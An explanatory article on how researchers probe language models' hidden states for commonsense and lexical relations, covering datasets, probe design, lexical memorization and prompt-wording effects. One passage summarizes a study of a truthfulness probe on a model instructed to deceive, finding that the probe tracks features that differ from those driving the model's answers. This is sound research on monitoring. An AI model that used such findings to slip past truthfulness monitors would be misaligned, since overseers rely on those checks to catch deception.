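# Probing language models for commonsense relations: what probe accuracy shows and how input edits test reliance

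## What is a commonsense relation, and what does it mean for a model to know one?

A commonsense relation is a named link between two everyday concepts. For example, candles are made of wax, a wheel is part of a car, and people use bridges to cross water. Most adults know many such facts but rarely have reason to write them down. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Although text is its only source for these facts, it usually answers correctly when asked what candles are made of.

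Researchers have two main ways to investigate an answer like that. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the relation from the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. Or they can edit the sentence so that the relation changes, and check whether the answer changes too. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model, partly because "the model knows that candles are made of wax" can mean more than one thing.

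### Triples, ConceptNet and WordNet

Researchers write a relation as a triple of first concept, relation, and second concept, such as (candle, MadeOf, wax). The order matters, since (wax, MadeOf, candle) is false. The databases ConceptNet and WordNet supply most of the triples in test data.

ConceptNet is a graph whose nodes are words and short phrases, with labelled edges between them. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million edges and a core set of 36 relations. The edge count overstates how much common sense the graph holds, because 18.1 million of the edges come from Wiktionary, the collaborative dictionary, and mostly supply vocabulary in many languages. The everyday relations come largely from Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers contributed ordinary facts, and from online games that collect such facts from players. ConceptNet's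 *Relations* documentation page gives brief definitions. IsA holds when every A is a B, as with car and vehicle. PartOf links a gearshift to a car, and UsedFor links a bridge to crossing water. The page defines MadeOf as "A is made of B", with bottle and plastic as the example.

Volunteers' contributions are uneven. ConceptNet lists decoration and providing light as uses of a candle, but also "focusing energy for a spell". The same entry classes a candle as a lamp, a fuel and a unit of luminous intensity, because a node usually stands for a word rather than one of its meanings.

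*WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a dictionary for computer programs that is organized by meaning. Each entry is a set of synonyms that share one sense, and relations link those senses. IsA links arrange the nouns in a hierarchy and can be chained. For example, a sugar maple is a maple and a maple is a tree, so a sugar maple is a tree. Part links cover components (brim and hat), members (ship and fleet) and substances (gin and martini). Princeton University no longer develops the original WordNet, but a community project maintains a successor, Open English Wordnet, whose *Downloads* page dates the newest edition to 31 December 2025.

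Neither database has the triple (candle, MadeOf, wax) in its entry for *candle*. ConceptNet's entry lists "a stick of wax" among the types of thing a candle is, and wax among the related terms, but has no "made of" heading. Open English Wordnet defines a candle as a "stick of wax with a wick in the middle", but links it only to a broader term (lamp), to its wick and to four kinds of candle. WordNet has a link for the substance a thing is made of, but nobody seems to have added one for *candle*.

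A triple missing from ConceptNet may still be true, so a researcher who labelled every unlisted pair "not MadeOf" could mark candle and wax as a wrong answer. Researchers often have to make their own negative examples, because ConceptNet has only four negative relations, such as NotUsedFor and NotCapableOf, and none covers MadeOf. For *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations and added 1,000 random pairs, such as dog and table, after checking that the words in each pair were not semantically related. Other test builders turn triples into questions. According to *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from ConceptNet triples such as (bird, AtLocation, countryside).

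### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Candle" may be one token or two, depending on the model. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. The list for "it" can therefore carry information about a candle mentioned earlier in the sentence.

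The list of numbers for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Larger models have more layers. Of the three models that Diera and Scherp study, Pythia-70M has 6, GPT-2 has 12 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. What the model has computed about candles is spread across them, so no single number normally stands for "wax" or "made of".

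After the last layer, the model has to turn numbers back into words. An output head, which is one more table of learned numbers with a row for each token in the vocabulary, gives every possible next token a score. Suppose the model must choose between "melt" and "rust". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between their scores is

score(melt) − score(rust) = (u_melt − u_rust) · h

where h is the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and u_melt and u_rust are the two rows of the output head. The choice therefore depends on h along a single direction, the difference between those two rows. A simple probe also reads h along a direction, w · h, but it learns w from labelled examples, and nothing forces the two directions to agree.

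*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that the two directions disagreed early in training. At step 512, a probe could decode from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's output head did not yet express the difference. Probes on the bare prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so the information was in the hidden states.

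### A candle on a hot, wet deck

Someone leaves a candle outside on a hot, wet deck. Will it melt or rust?

The right answer depends on the material rather than the weather, because heat would help a thing melt and water would help it rust. A person who thinks it through reasons that candles are made of wax and that wax melts, and a model might compute something similar. But people often write about candles melting and hardly ever about candles rusting, so a model could also prefer "melt" based on the word "candle" alone, without using any information about wax.

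Both models answer "melt", so that answer doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, we can add to the question that this candle is a decorative one made of steel. A model that relies on the material should now switch to "rust", while one that relies on the word "candle" will still answer "melt".

### Decodable, encoded, relied on

With that in place, "the model knows (candle, MadeOf, wax)" splits into three claims.

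The weakest claim is that the relation is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from hidden states with better than chance accuracy. A researcher trains the probe on many word pairs, some linked by MadeOf and some not, and then tests it on pairs that were not in the training set, such as candle and wax. The claim concerns accuracy over a set of pairs, because success with one pair would prove nothing. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that this accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model and its training data, though people tend to report it as a fact about the model alone.

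Saying that hidden states *encode* the relation is a stronger claim than saying that it is decodable, because it also requires that neither the probe's own learning nor a shortcut in the dataset explains the accuracy. Suppose that wax, wood and plastic appear in the dataset only as the second word of true MadeOf pairs. A probe can then score well just by detecting one of those words. It would label candle and wax correctly, but it would also label cloud and wax as a true pair. The relation is decodable here because the score is high, but the score is not evidence that the model encodes it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same worry about grammar, where a probe that seems to find nouns and verbs may only be recognizing individual words. A powerful probe can also memorize facts about materials from its training examples, so that it learns the relation itself and uses the hidden states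 only to identify the words.

Papers define "encode" differently, and some use it for anything a probe can decode. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter definition with three conditions for a hidden state to encode an answer. First, a probe must recover the answer from the hidden state. Second, the same probe must recover the opposite answer when a small change of wording reverses what the evidence supports. Third, comparable probes built on uninformative directions must stay at chance. In the candle example, the second condition would require the probe's output to change when the wording changes from "wax" to "steel".

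A model *relies* on a relation if changing the relation would change its answer. Its hidden states may well encode that candles are made of wax, even if it answers "melt" only because the words "candle" and "melt" often appear together. In that case, the model encodes the relation but doesn't rely on it, at least for this question.

Ding and Zhang found a roughly similar, wide gap between what a probe recovers from a model's hidden states and what the model answers. They gave eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 yes-or-no questions in which the prompt set up a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported with at least 96.9 percent accuracy on every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time. This differs from the candle case because the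 probe recovered the answer itself, not a relation that leads to it.

The size of the gap between probing and prompting depends on the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) scored models on picking out texts with parallel rhetorical structure, using a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.93 with a probe and 0.18 with prompting. On finding stories with analogous plots, open models scored about 0.35 with either method. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the rhetorical task from prompts alone, so at least some of the gap there is specific to small open models.

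With real probes, reliance does not necessarily imply the other two claims. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf could steer the output with a vector that represents the task, even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to recover the answer. These cases are few, but they show that we can't conclude a model doesn't use information just because a probe fails to find it.

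### Which test bears on which claim

A probe's accuracy is direct evidence of decodability. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, but does not show whether the model uses it. To test whether decodable information is also encoded, researchers add controls. They may train the probe on arbitrary labels to see how well it memorizes them or, as Diera and Scherp did, keep the words in the training pairs out of the test pairs.

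Testing whether a model relies on a relation requires an intervention. The simplest is an input edit, such as the sentence that changes the candle from wax to steel, paired with a control edit of similar size that doesn't change the material, such as saying that the candle is blue. If the model's prediction changes from "melt" to "rust" after the first edit but stays "melt" after the second, that is evidence of reliance. Researchers can also edit hidden states directly while the model runs, but what this shows depends on what they measure afterwards. Diera and Scherp switched internal features off and on and recorded the effect on their probe, but made no claim about the model's output.

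Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include use. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a piece of information only if, among other things, the system uses that information to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that including the task in the criteria makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. Reliance, however, does seem to depend on the task. A model might use the fact that a candle is made of wax to decide whether it melts but ignore that fact when deciding whether it floats, so a claim of reliance is incomplete unless it specifies the question.

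The distinction matters to anyone who uses a model's internal states to predict its behavior. A developer whose probe detects MadeOf almost perfectly might expect the model to handle the steel candle correctly. If the model bases its answer on the word "candle", the developer will be wrong in the unusual case, where a prediction would have been useful. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a higher-stakes case, a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is instructed to deceive. They split the hidden states into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, far more than expected by chance but still a small minority.

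Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe's output showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 24 percent when the researchers removed the probe-only features and by 5 percent when they removed the shared ones.

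## How is a model probed for a relation, and how well do probes score?

To probe a model for MadeOf, a researcher needs labeled word pairs. The positive pairs can come from a database such as ConceptNet, but the researcher usually has to make up the negative ones, and how they are chosen largely determines how hard the test is. If every negative is a random pair such as dog and table, the probe only has to detect that candle and wax are related. Candle and flame make a harder negative, because the two are related but nobody makes candles out of flame. The reversed pair, wax and candle, is harder still, because the probe has to detect the direction of the relation.

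The share of negative examples also affects how high a probe's accuracy can be without the probe learning anything. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it answered directly, then trained probes to predict which copied states would produce the right answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, only about 17 percent did, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right about 83 percent of the time. The paper therefore reports the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5 whatever the share of negatives.

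### From a word pair to a vector

Next, the researcher puts the pair into a sentence, which must not reveal the label as "a candle is made of wax" would. Diera and Scherp used three neutral sentences, including "Consider A and B together" and "The word A relates to B". The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and saves the hidden states from every layer.

The probe needs a single vector, but each layer produces one hidden state per token. If each word is one token, "The word candle relates to wax" produces six hidden states at each layer. Diera and Scherp averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), in which the probe had to tell right answers from wrong ones, used only the hidden state of the last token.

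The difference matters because GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right. The hidden state at "candle" can't depend on "wax", which comes later. Only the last of the six hidden states can hold information about how the two words are connected, and averaging mixes it with five that can't. The average still preserves information about each word separately, which helps a probe that uses lexical memorization, or learning which words tend to appear in positive pairs.

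### Fitting and testing the probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a yes-or-no label it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the vector, rescaled so that each of its numbers has the same average and spread across the training set. The probe learns w, a list with one weight for each number in h, and b, a constant. The result p is its estimate of the probability that MadeOf links the two words. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

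−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a positive pair and 0 for a negative one. The part in brackets, averaged over the training examples, makes confident mistakes costly. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. If there are several relations to tell apart, the probe learns a separate w and b for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

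p_k = e^(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j · h + b_j)

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so Diera and Scherp's probe has slightly more weights per class than the roughly 4,000 word pairs it trains on. A probe with that many weights can fit labels that follow no pattern, so researchers test probes on pairs left out of training, and some also run control tasks with arbitrary labels.

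The word pairs used for testing must not appear in the training set, even in a different sentence. If "Consider candle and wax together" is in the training set and "candle and wax are connected" is in the test set, the probe can succeed by remembering the pair. Diera and Scherp split the pairs first, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and only then put them into sentences. They also let no word appear on both sides of the split, which makes the test harder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* addresses a similar problem, that hidden states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, by keeping all the states from one question on the same side of the split.

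Researchers fit a new probe at each layer, so they must choose which layer to report. *LUMOS* chose the best layer on a separate development set and then scored that layer's probe on the test set. Diera and Scherp reported the highest test accuracy of any layer, which slightly inflates the result because the highest of 32 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. They also reported the average over all layers, which doesn't have this problem.

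### Scores for four WordNet relations

Diera and Scherp's probe sorts pairs into five equal-sized classes, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Two of the relations are IsA read in opposite directions, with hypernymy going from a word to a more general one and hyponymy to a more specific one. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each class.

| Class | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
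|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random pair | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Every score is far above chance, even for the smallest model, and rises with model size. All four relations are therefore decodable by the definition in the previous section. The four don't include MadeOf, so the experiment gives no score for that relation, though it shows how one would test candle and wax.

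Diera and Scherp describe the same order of difficulty in all three models, with synonymy hardest, but the Llama scores don't clearly support this. The margin of error on most of these scores is about 0.03, so 0.75 and 0.74 are effectively tied. Across all layers, the average score was 0.66 for hypernymy and 0.72 for synonymy, which reverses the order.

The result for antonyms is surprising because words like "happy" and "sad" appear in much the same contexts (a happy person, a sad person), so we might expect a model that learns from contexts to confuse opposites with synonyms. Diera and Scherp found that cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, barely distinguished the two kinds of pair in the middle layers of any model, but the probe still separated them. Cosine similarity uses every direction in the hidden states, while a probe can give more weight to the few directions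 in which opposites and synonyms differ.

The relations seem to be decodable through most of the model, although the researchers concluded that the evidence concentrates in the middle layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its accuracy, and got a point near the middle for every relation. But equal accuracy at every layer would also put this average at the exact middle, and accuracy varied little with depth. The best single layer differed between relations, with wide margins of error.

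Two further tests show how much the scores depend on the set-up. In the first, Diera and Scherp reversed the word order in the hypernym and hyponym pairs and swapped the correct labels to match, since a hypernym pair such as dog and animal becomes a hyponym pair when reversed. A probe that detects direction should do equally well in either order. On Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy, while random pairs stayed at 0.91. The starting scores for the two relations are higher than in the table; this test left out synonyms and antonyms, which may have made the task easier. The smaller models showed similar drops. So the probe detects direction to some extent, but part of its score on hyponyms depends on which word comes first.

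In the second test, Diera and Scherp gave the Llama probe sentences of a kind it had not been trained on. Average accuracy over the layers fell by 25 percentage points with the sentence "A occurs with B" and by 17 points with the bare word pair. Accuracy at the best layer fell less. They take this to mean that the information is still in the hidden states but the trained probe reads it less well in a new context. That is plausible, but it also means that a probe's score depends partly on the sentences the researcher chose.

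### Removing features from the probe's input

Accuracy doesn't show which parts of a hidden state a probe depends on. To find out, Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. For each relation, they selected the features that a probe weighted most heavily, 256 for Llama and 296 for each of the smaller models.

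They then set the selected features to zero in pairs that had the relation, and inserted those features into random pairs that didn't. After each change, they measured the probe's margin, which is its score for that relation minus its highest score among the other three relations. They also counted how often the probe changed its label.

On Llama, removing the features changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect for 62 percent of antonym pairs, 41 percent of hyponym pairs, 35 percent of hypernym pairs and 24 percent of synonym pairs. Inserting them raised the share of random pairs that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. The effects were much smaller on Pythia and GPT-2, where removal never changed more than 21 percent of labels. Features picked at random had less than a tenth of the effect.

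The researchers measured these effects only on the probe, not on Llama's own output. The comparison with random features is also weaker evidence than it seems. A linear probe multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, so removing the features with the largest weights will nearly always change the total more than removing a random selection.

On Llama, inserting the hypernymy features usually produced a hypernymy label, but removing them left most correct labels in place, so other features must have been enough to support the label. Hyponymy was easier to remove, which Diera and Scherp connect with its larger drop under word reversal.

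### Asking the model directly

A fill-in-the-blank query tests for a relation without a probe. The researcher writes "A candle is made of ___" and checks which words the model assigns the highest probability. These probabilities come from the model's own output head, so the result doesn't depend on what a separate classifier learned during training.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) made this a standard test. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact. Much of the early work used BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. To test common sense, Petroni and colleagues took 11,458 ConceptNet facts with one-token answers, found sentences in which volunteers had stated them, and hid the answer. The larger version of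 BERT ranked the expected word first for 19.2 percent of the facts. A baseline that always gave the most frequent answers for each relation scored 4.8 percent, and ELMo, an older model, scored 6.2 percent at best.

Some of the BERT answers marked wrong were reasonable. For "Birds have ___", the expected answer was "feathers", but BERT ranked "wings" higher. For "A pond is for ___", it ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" above the expected answer, "fish". Because ConceptNet is missing some correct answers, strict scoring against it undercounts how many a model gets right.

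Scores can also overstate what a model knows, most clearly for MadeOf. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, tested BERT on 37 ConceptNet relations, and MadeOf was among the best. The larger BERT ranked a correct material first for 19 percent of the 316 test items and had, on average, about half of the correct answers in its top ten. But when the researchers examined the predictions for 100 of these items, they found that the smaller BERT gave much the same list each time. "Wood" was near the top for most items, and was BERT's first answer for what butter is made of. "Metal" and "glass" were near the top for more than 70 percent of the items.

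That list works well for chairs and bottles, so it gets a respectable score even though it depends little on the object. BERT had learned what sort of word follows "made of", but it is harder to tell from the total score whether it had learned what any particular object is made of.

In *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, Loureiro and Jorge (2022) report that BERT completed "A mouse is made of ___" with wood, clay and bone. Part of the problem is that "mouse" has several meanings, so they added a special token to BERT's vocabulary for each WordNet sense, which let them ask about one meaning at a time. The top answers were then kinds of bone and leg for the rodent, and kinds of plastic and glass for the computer device. For the third sense, a timid person, the answers still included redwood.

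The number of permitted answers also affects the score. With about 5,000 common word senses as candidates, Loureiro and Jorge's model ranked the expected one first 24 percent of the time. On a larger test with nearly 118,000 senses, many of them rare, it did so 7 percent of the time. A fill-in score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates.

### Correcting for the popular answer

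Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, had a way to deal with answers like "wood". Instead of asking how likely the second concept is, they asked how much more likely it becomes once the model sees the first. For a triple with first concept h, relation r and second concept t, the score is

log p(t | h, r) − log p(t | r)

The model computes both probabilities. For the second, the researcher hides the first concept as well, as in "A ___ is made of ___".

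Suppose that a model completes "A candle is made of ___" with "wood" at a probability of 0.20 and "wax" at 0.10. Ranked in the ordinary way, wood wins. Now hide "candle", and suppose that wood rises to 0.25 while wax drops to 0.01. The score for wood is log(0.20/0.25), or about −0.2, and the score for wax is log(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. Mentioning the candle made wax ten times more likely and wood slightly less likely, so wax comes out ahead. (The numbers are invented.)

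In practice, Feldman and colleagues gave the first term an adjustable weight and averaged the result with the same calculation run in the other direction. They used this average to sort 2,400 triples, half of them true and half with one element randomly replaced. Their F1 score, which combines the share of true triples found with the share of accepted triples that were true, was 78.8 out of 100. The best model trained on ConceptNet triples scored 89.2, but this training seems to have helped mainly with triples from ConceptNet. On triples extracted from Wikipedia, human raters gave the untrained method's top 100 choices an average of 3.0 out of 4, against 2.5 to 2.6 for the trained models' choices.

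### Larger models and word counts

*Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier tests on 13 models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 32 relations, GPT-3's top 100 predictions included 45 percent of the correct answers, compared with 38 percent for GPT-2 and 25 percent for the first GPT. Larger models still repeated materials in their answers for MadeOf.

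Models also mixed up synonyms and antonyms. When Kwon and colleagues asked for a synonym and then an antonym of the same word, 59 percent of GPT-2's top ten answers were the same, as were 33 percent of GPT-3's. Yet Diera and Scherp's probe recognized 73 percent of antonym pairs from the hidden states of a smaller GPT-2. Recognizing a pair is easier than producing a word, but this is another case where a probe makes a model look better than its answers do.

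In the 2022 experiments, Kwon and colleagues also counted how often the two concepts of each triple occurred together in BERT's training text. BERT did better on pairs that often occurred together. Among pairs with the same joint count, it did worse when the first concept was more common overall. Both patterns suggest that BERT's successes may have come from learning how often one word accompanies another, which Petroni and colleagues had already raised as a possible explanation of their own results.

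Further training greatly raises the scores. After Kwon and colleagues trained the larger BERT on some of the ConceptNet triples, the share of correct answers in its top ten for the remaining triples rose from 19 to 56 percent. Some of that gain must come from the new training, but some may be knowledge BERT already had and couldn't express in the required form, and the score doesn't separate the two.

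These models date from 2018 to 2020. Their scores help in understanding the test, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would name the right material.

### How much the wording matters

The wording of the sentence around the gap can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Using the same BERT model and triples throughout, Feldman and colleagues got an F1 score of 68.8 when they strung the words of a triple together ("ferret at location pet store"). Using one fixed sentence per relation raised the score to 72.2, and correcting the grammar raised it to 74.4. The score reached 78.8 when they used GPT-2 to choose the most natural of many candidate sentences.

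Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, measured the effect of wording more systematically, though on facts about named people and places rather than common sense. They wrote at least five sentences with the same meaning for each of 32 relations and tested them on four models. For the relation between a person and the languages they speak, the larger BERT was right 3.9 percent of the time with the worst sentence and 65.4 percent with the best. Averaged over all relations, it scored 23 percent with the worst sentences and 47 percent with the best.

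The order of the four models also changed with the wording on 31 of the 32 relations. Across four ways of saying that one thing owns another, three different models came first. Small changes to the name in the question could change the answer too. BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".

Petroni and colleagues argued that testing with a single sentence gives a lower bound on the knowledge stored in a model, since a better sentence might bring out more. This is reasonable when the model fails, because a model that doesn't complete "A candle consists of ___" with "wax" may still do so for "A candle is made from ___". The argument is less convincing when the model succeeds, because a sentence can also favor the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a wording that makes BERT predict "wood" more often will improve its score on tables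 and chairs without adding any information about either to the model.

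## Can a probe score well without detecting the relation?

A probe can score well on word pairs by learning about each word separately, like the probe that accepts cloud and wax because it only detects "wax". Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) describe the same problem with IsA in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*. After training on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), a classifier may accept every pair ending in "animal", including (sofa, animal). This mistake won't lower its score if the test set has no such pairs.

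Researchers call this lexical memorization. Omer Levy and colleagues drew attention to it in 2015 in work on word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the contexts where it appears in a large body of text. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) reports that Levy and colleagues tested two standard classifiers on five datasets and concluded that both had learned which second words are usually right, without checking them against the first word. *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons* (Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that a classifier given only one word of each pair came within 10 percentage points of one given both.

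### Why a linear probe can't match two separate words

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Let x be the vector for the first word and y the vector for the second, each computed without reference to the other. The researcher joins them end to end and trains a linear probe on the result. Half of the probe's weights then multiply x and the other half multiply y:

score(x, y) = w₁ · x + w₂ · y + b

Roller and Erk point out that no term in this formula depends on both words. The score is one number for the first word plus one number for the second, or f(x) + g(y) if we fold the constant b into one of them. Subtracting or averaging the vectors instead of joining them gives a score of the same form. For example, w · (y − x) = w · y − w · x.

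Four word pairs are enough to show the consequence. For MadeOf, (candle, wax) and (nail, iron) are true, while (candle, iron) and (nail, wax) are false. The probe gives the two true pairs a combined score of

[f(candle) + g(wax)] + [f(nail) + g(iron)]

and the two false pairs a combined score of

[f(candle) + g(iron)] + [f(nail) + g(wax)]

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the totals are equal. But a probe that labelled all four pairs correctly would score both true pairs above its cut-off and both false pairs below it, making the first total larger than the second. The probe must therefore mislabel at least one pair.

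The probe can still classify three of the four pairs correctly. With f(candle) = 0, f(nail) = 2, g(wax) = 1, g(iron) = −1 and a cut-off of zero, it accepts both true pairs, (candle, wax) and (nail, iron), and rejects (candle, iron). It wrongly accepts (nail, wax), with a score of 3, the highest of the four.

Put another way, such a probe ranks materials in the same order for every object. If wax outscores iron for candles, it outscores iron for nails, bridges and frying pans too. More training data can't change this, and neither can longer vectors. The probe needs a term that combines the two words, such as

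score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

where W is a table of learned weights, one for each pairing of a number in x with a number in y. This is a bilinear probe. Suppose that candle and wax both have the vector (1, 0), and that nail and iron both have (0, 1). If W simply multiplies matching positions and adds up the results, the true pairs score 1 and the false pairs score 0, so any cut-off in between gets all four right. A probe with a hidden layer between its input and its output can also escape the limit.

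### When the limit doesn't apply

The argument assumes that the model computes x and y separately. When a model reads both words in one sentence, a direction in the hidden state at "wax" could encode whether wax matches "candle", and a linear probe could then label all four pairs correctly. Diera and Scherp's probe read hidden states from such sentences, so the limit did not apply to it. However, nothing in its training favored this information over information about each word alone.

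For some relations, an additive score is enough. Whether a house is bigger than a chair depends on the size of each, so a probe can estimate the two sizes separately and subtract. Goel and colleagues tested comparisons of size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed, using word vectors (GloVe) and the language models ELMo and BERT. With about 100 training comparisons per attribute, linear probes chose correctly between "greater", "less" and "about equal" 74 to 77 percent of the time. Adding hidden layers raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

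Goel and colleagues then used the linear probe's weights to give each object a single score and ranked the objects by that score. For pairs with a clear "greater" or "less" answer, looking up which object ranked higher was about as accurate as running the original probe. The probes did much worse on pairs that people judged about equal, getting 12 to 33 percent right. The researchers point out that only a tenth of the training labels were for such pairs, and that a ranking gives little information about how close two objects are.

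Nearly all the objects in this test had appeared in training, so the probes could have memorized a size for each one. To check, Goel and colleagues applied the size probes to 486 comparisons from another dataset, in which only a third of the words had appeared in training. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time, so the vectors evidently contained size information about new objects.

MadeOf is different because placing words on a scale can't pair wax with candles and iron with nails. The vector for "candle" might encode softness, and a probe could learn that soft things are made of soft materials, but it would still have to compare the two words to check that both are soft.

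### What the probe learns about a single word

Roller and Erk tested whether a linear classifier stores a list of its training words, as the name "lexical memorization" suggests. They took the half of the classifier's weights that applies to the more general word of an IsA pair and looked for the vocabulary words whose vectors were most similar to it. If the classifier had merely memorized its training words, those words should have dominated the results, but very few of them appeared.

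Next, Roller and Erk compared the same weights with vectors for grammatical contexts. On two of their four datasets, most of the closest contexts involved "such as" or "including", as in "animals such as cats". The classifier had learned to recognize words that often introduce examples, which is a good sign that a word names a general category. This works even for category words that were not in the training data. But the classifier is still using a fact about one word, because it detects that "animals such as" is common without detecting which examples usually follow.

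A MadeOf probe might only recognize words that often follow "made of". It could identify wax as a material even if wax never appeared in its training set. It would correctly accept (candle, wax) and reject (candle, table), but it would also wrongly accept (nail, wax).

### Keeping test words out of training

The standard defence against memorization is a word-disjoint split. The researcher divides the words, instead of the pairs, between training and testing, and discards every pair with one word on each side. If 80 percent of the words go to training and words pair up at random, 64 percent of the pairs remain for training, 4 percent remain for testing, and 32 percent are lost.

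Shwartz and colleagues measured the effect on IsA. The best classifier that used only word vectors had an F1 score of 0.75 with a random split of 70,679 pairs and 0.64 with a word-disjoint split, which left 28,295 pairs. They also kept the training words separate from the words in the validation pairs, which are used to choose the classifier's settings. When the two sets of words overlapped, the procedure favored settings that helped the classifier memorize.

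Memorization probably doesn't account for the whole drop. The word-disjoint training set was less than half the size of the random one, which would lower the score anyway. Shwartz and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the two word vectors and uses only the phrases that connect the words in text, such as "X is a Y". Its score fell by nearly as much, from 0.76 to 0.66. They attribute that fall to its reliance on overly general phrases. For instance, "Chocolate is a big problem" has the form of an IsA statement.

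They also argue that word-disjoint testing can be too strict for practical use. Someone extending a database of IsA relations will usually ask about words the classifier has already met in other pairs, so it helps if the classifier has learned that "animal" often names a category. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to build a useful classifier, but less so if the aim is to find out what a language model encodes, because what the probe learned from labelled examples is then credited to the model.

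A strict split stops the probe from memorizing that wax was a right answer, but the probe can still recognize that wax is a material. Whether that is enough to score well depends on the negative pairs.

### Building negatives from the same words

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and trained classifiers to sort the differences into 15 types of relation. The classifiers were very accurate when every test pair had one of the 15 relations, but they did poorly when the researchers added random pairs, most of which had none of them. Adding artificially generated negative pairs to the training data improved the results substantially.

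The hardest negatives for MadeOf reuse the words of the true pairs by giving each object another object's material, as in the four-pair example. If every word appears equally often in true and false pairs, and in the same position, the four-pair argument extends to the whole set, so an additive probe must give true and false pairs the same average score. It can still label more than half of the pairs correctly, as the three-out-of-four case shows, but popularity alone no longer separates the two groups. One of Roller and Erk's datasets had shuffled negatives of this kind, and the "such as" signal was much weaker there.

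Swapped pairs need some checking, because swapping can produce true pairs by accident. Exchanging the materials of (table, wood) and (bottle, glass) gives (table, glass), and many tables are made of glass.

Another option is to use no training examples. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compared trained classifiers with fixed formulas for IsA. One formula measures how many of the first word's contexts the second word shares, on the theory that "animal" appears in most of the contexts where "dog" does. Such a formula uses both words and has no training examples to memorize. The trained classifiers generally scored higher, but their results depended on their training examples, while the formulas were more robust. No single formula worked best on every dataset.

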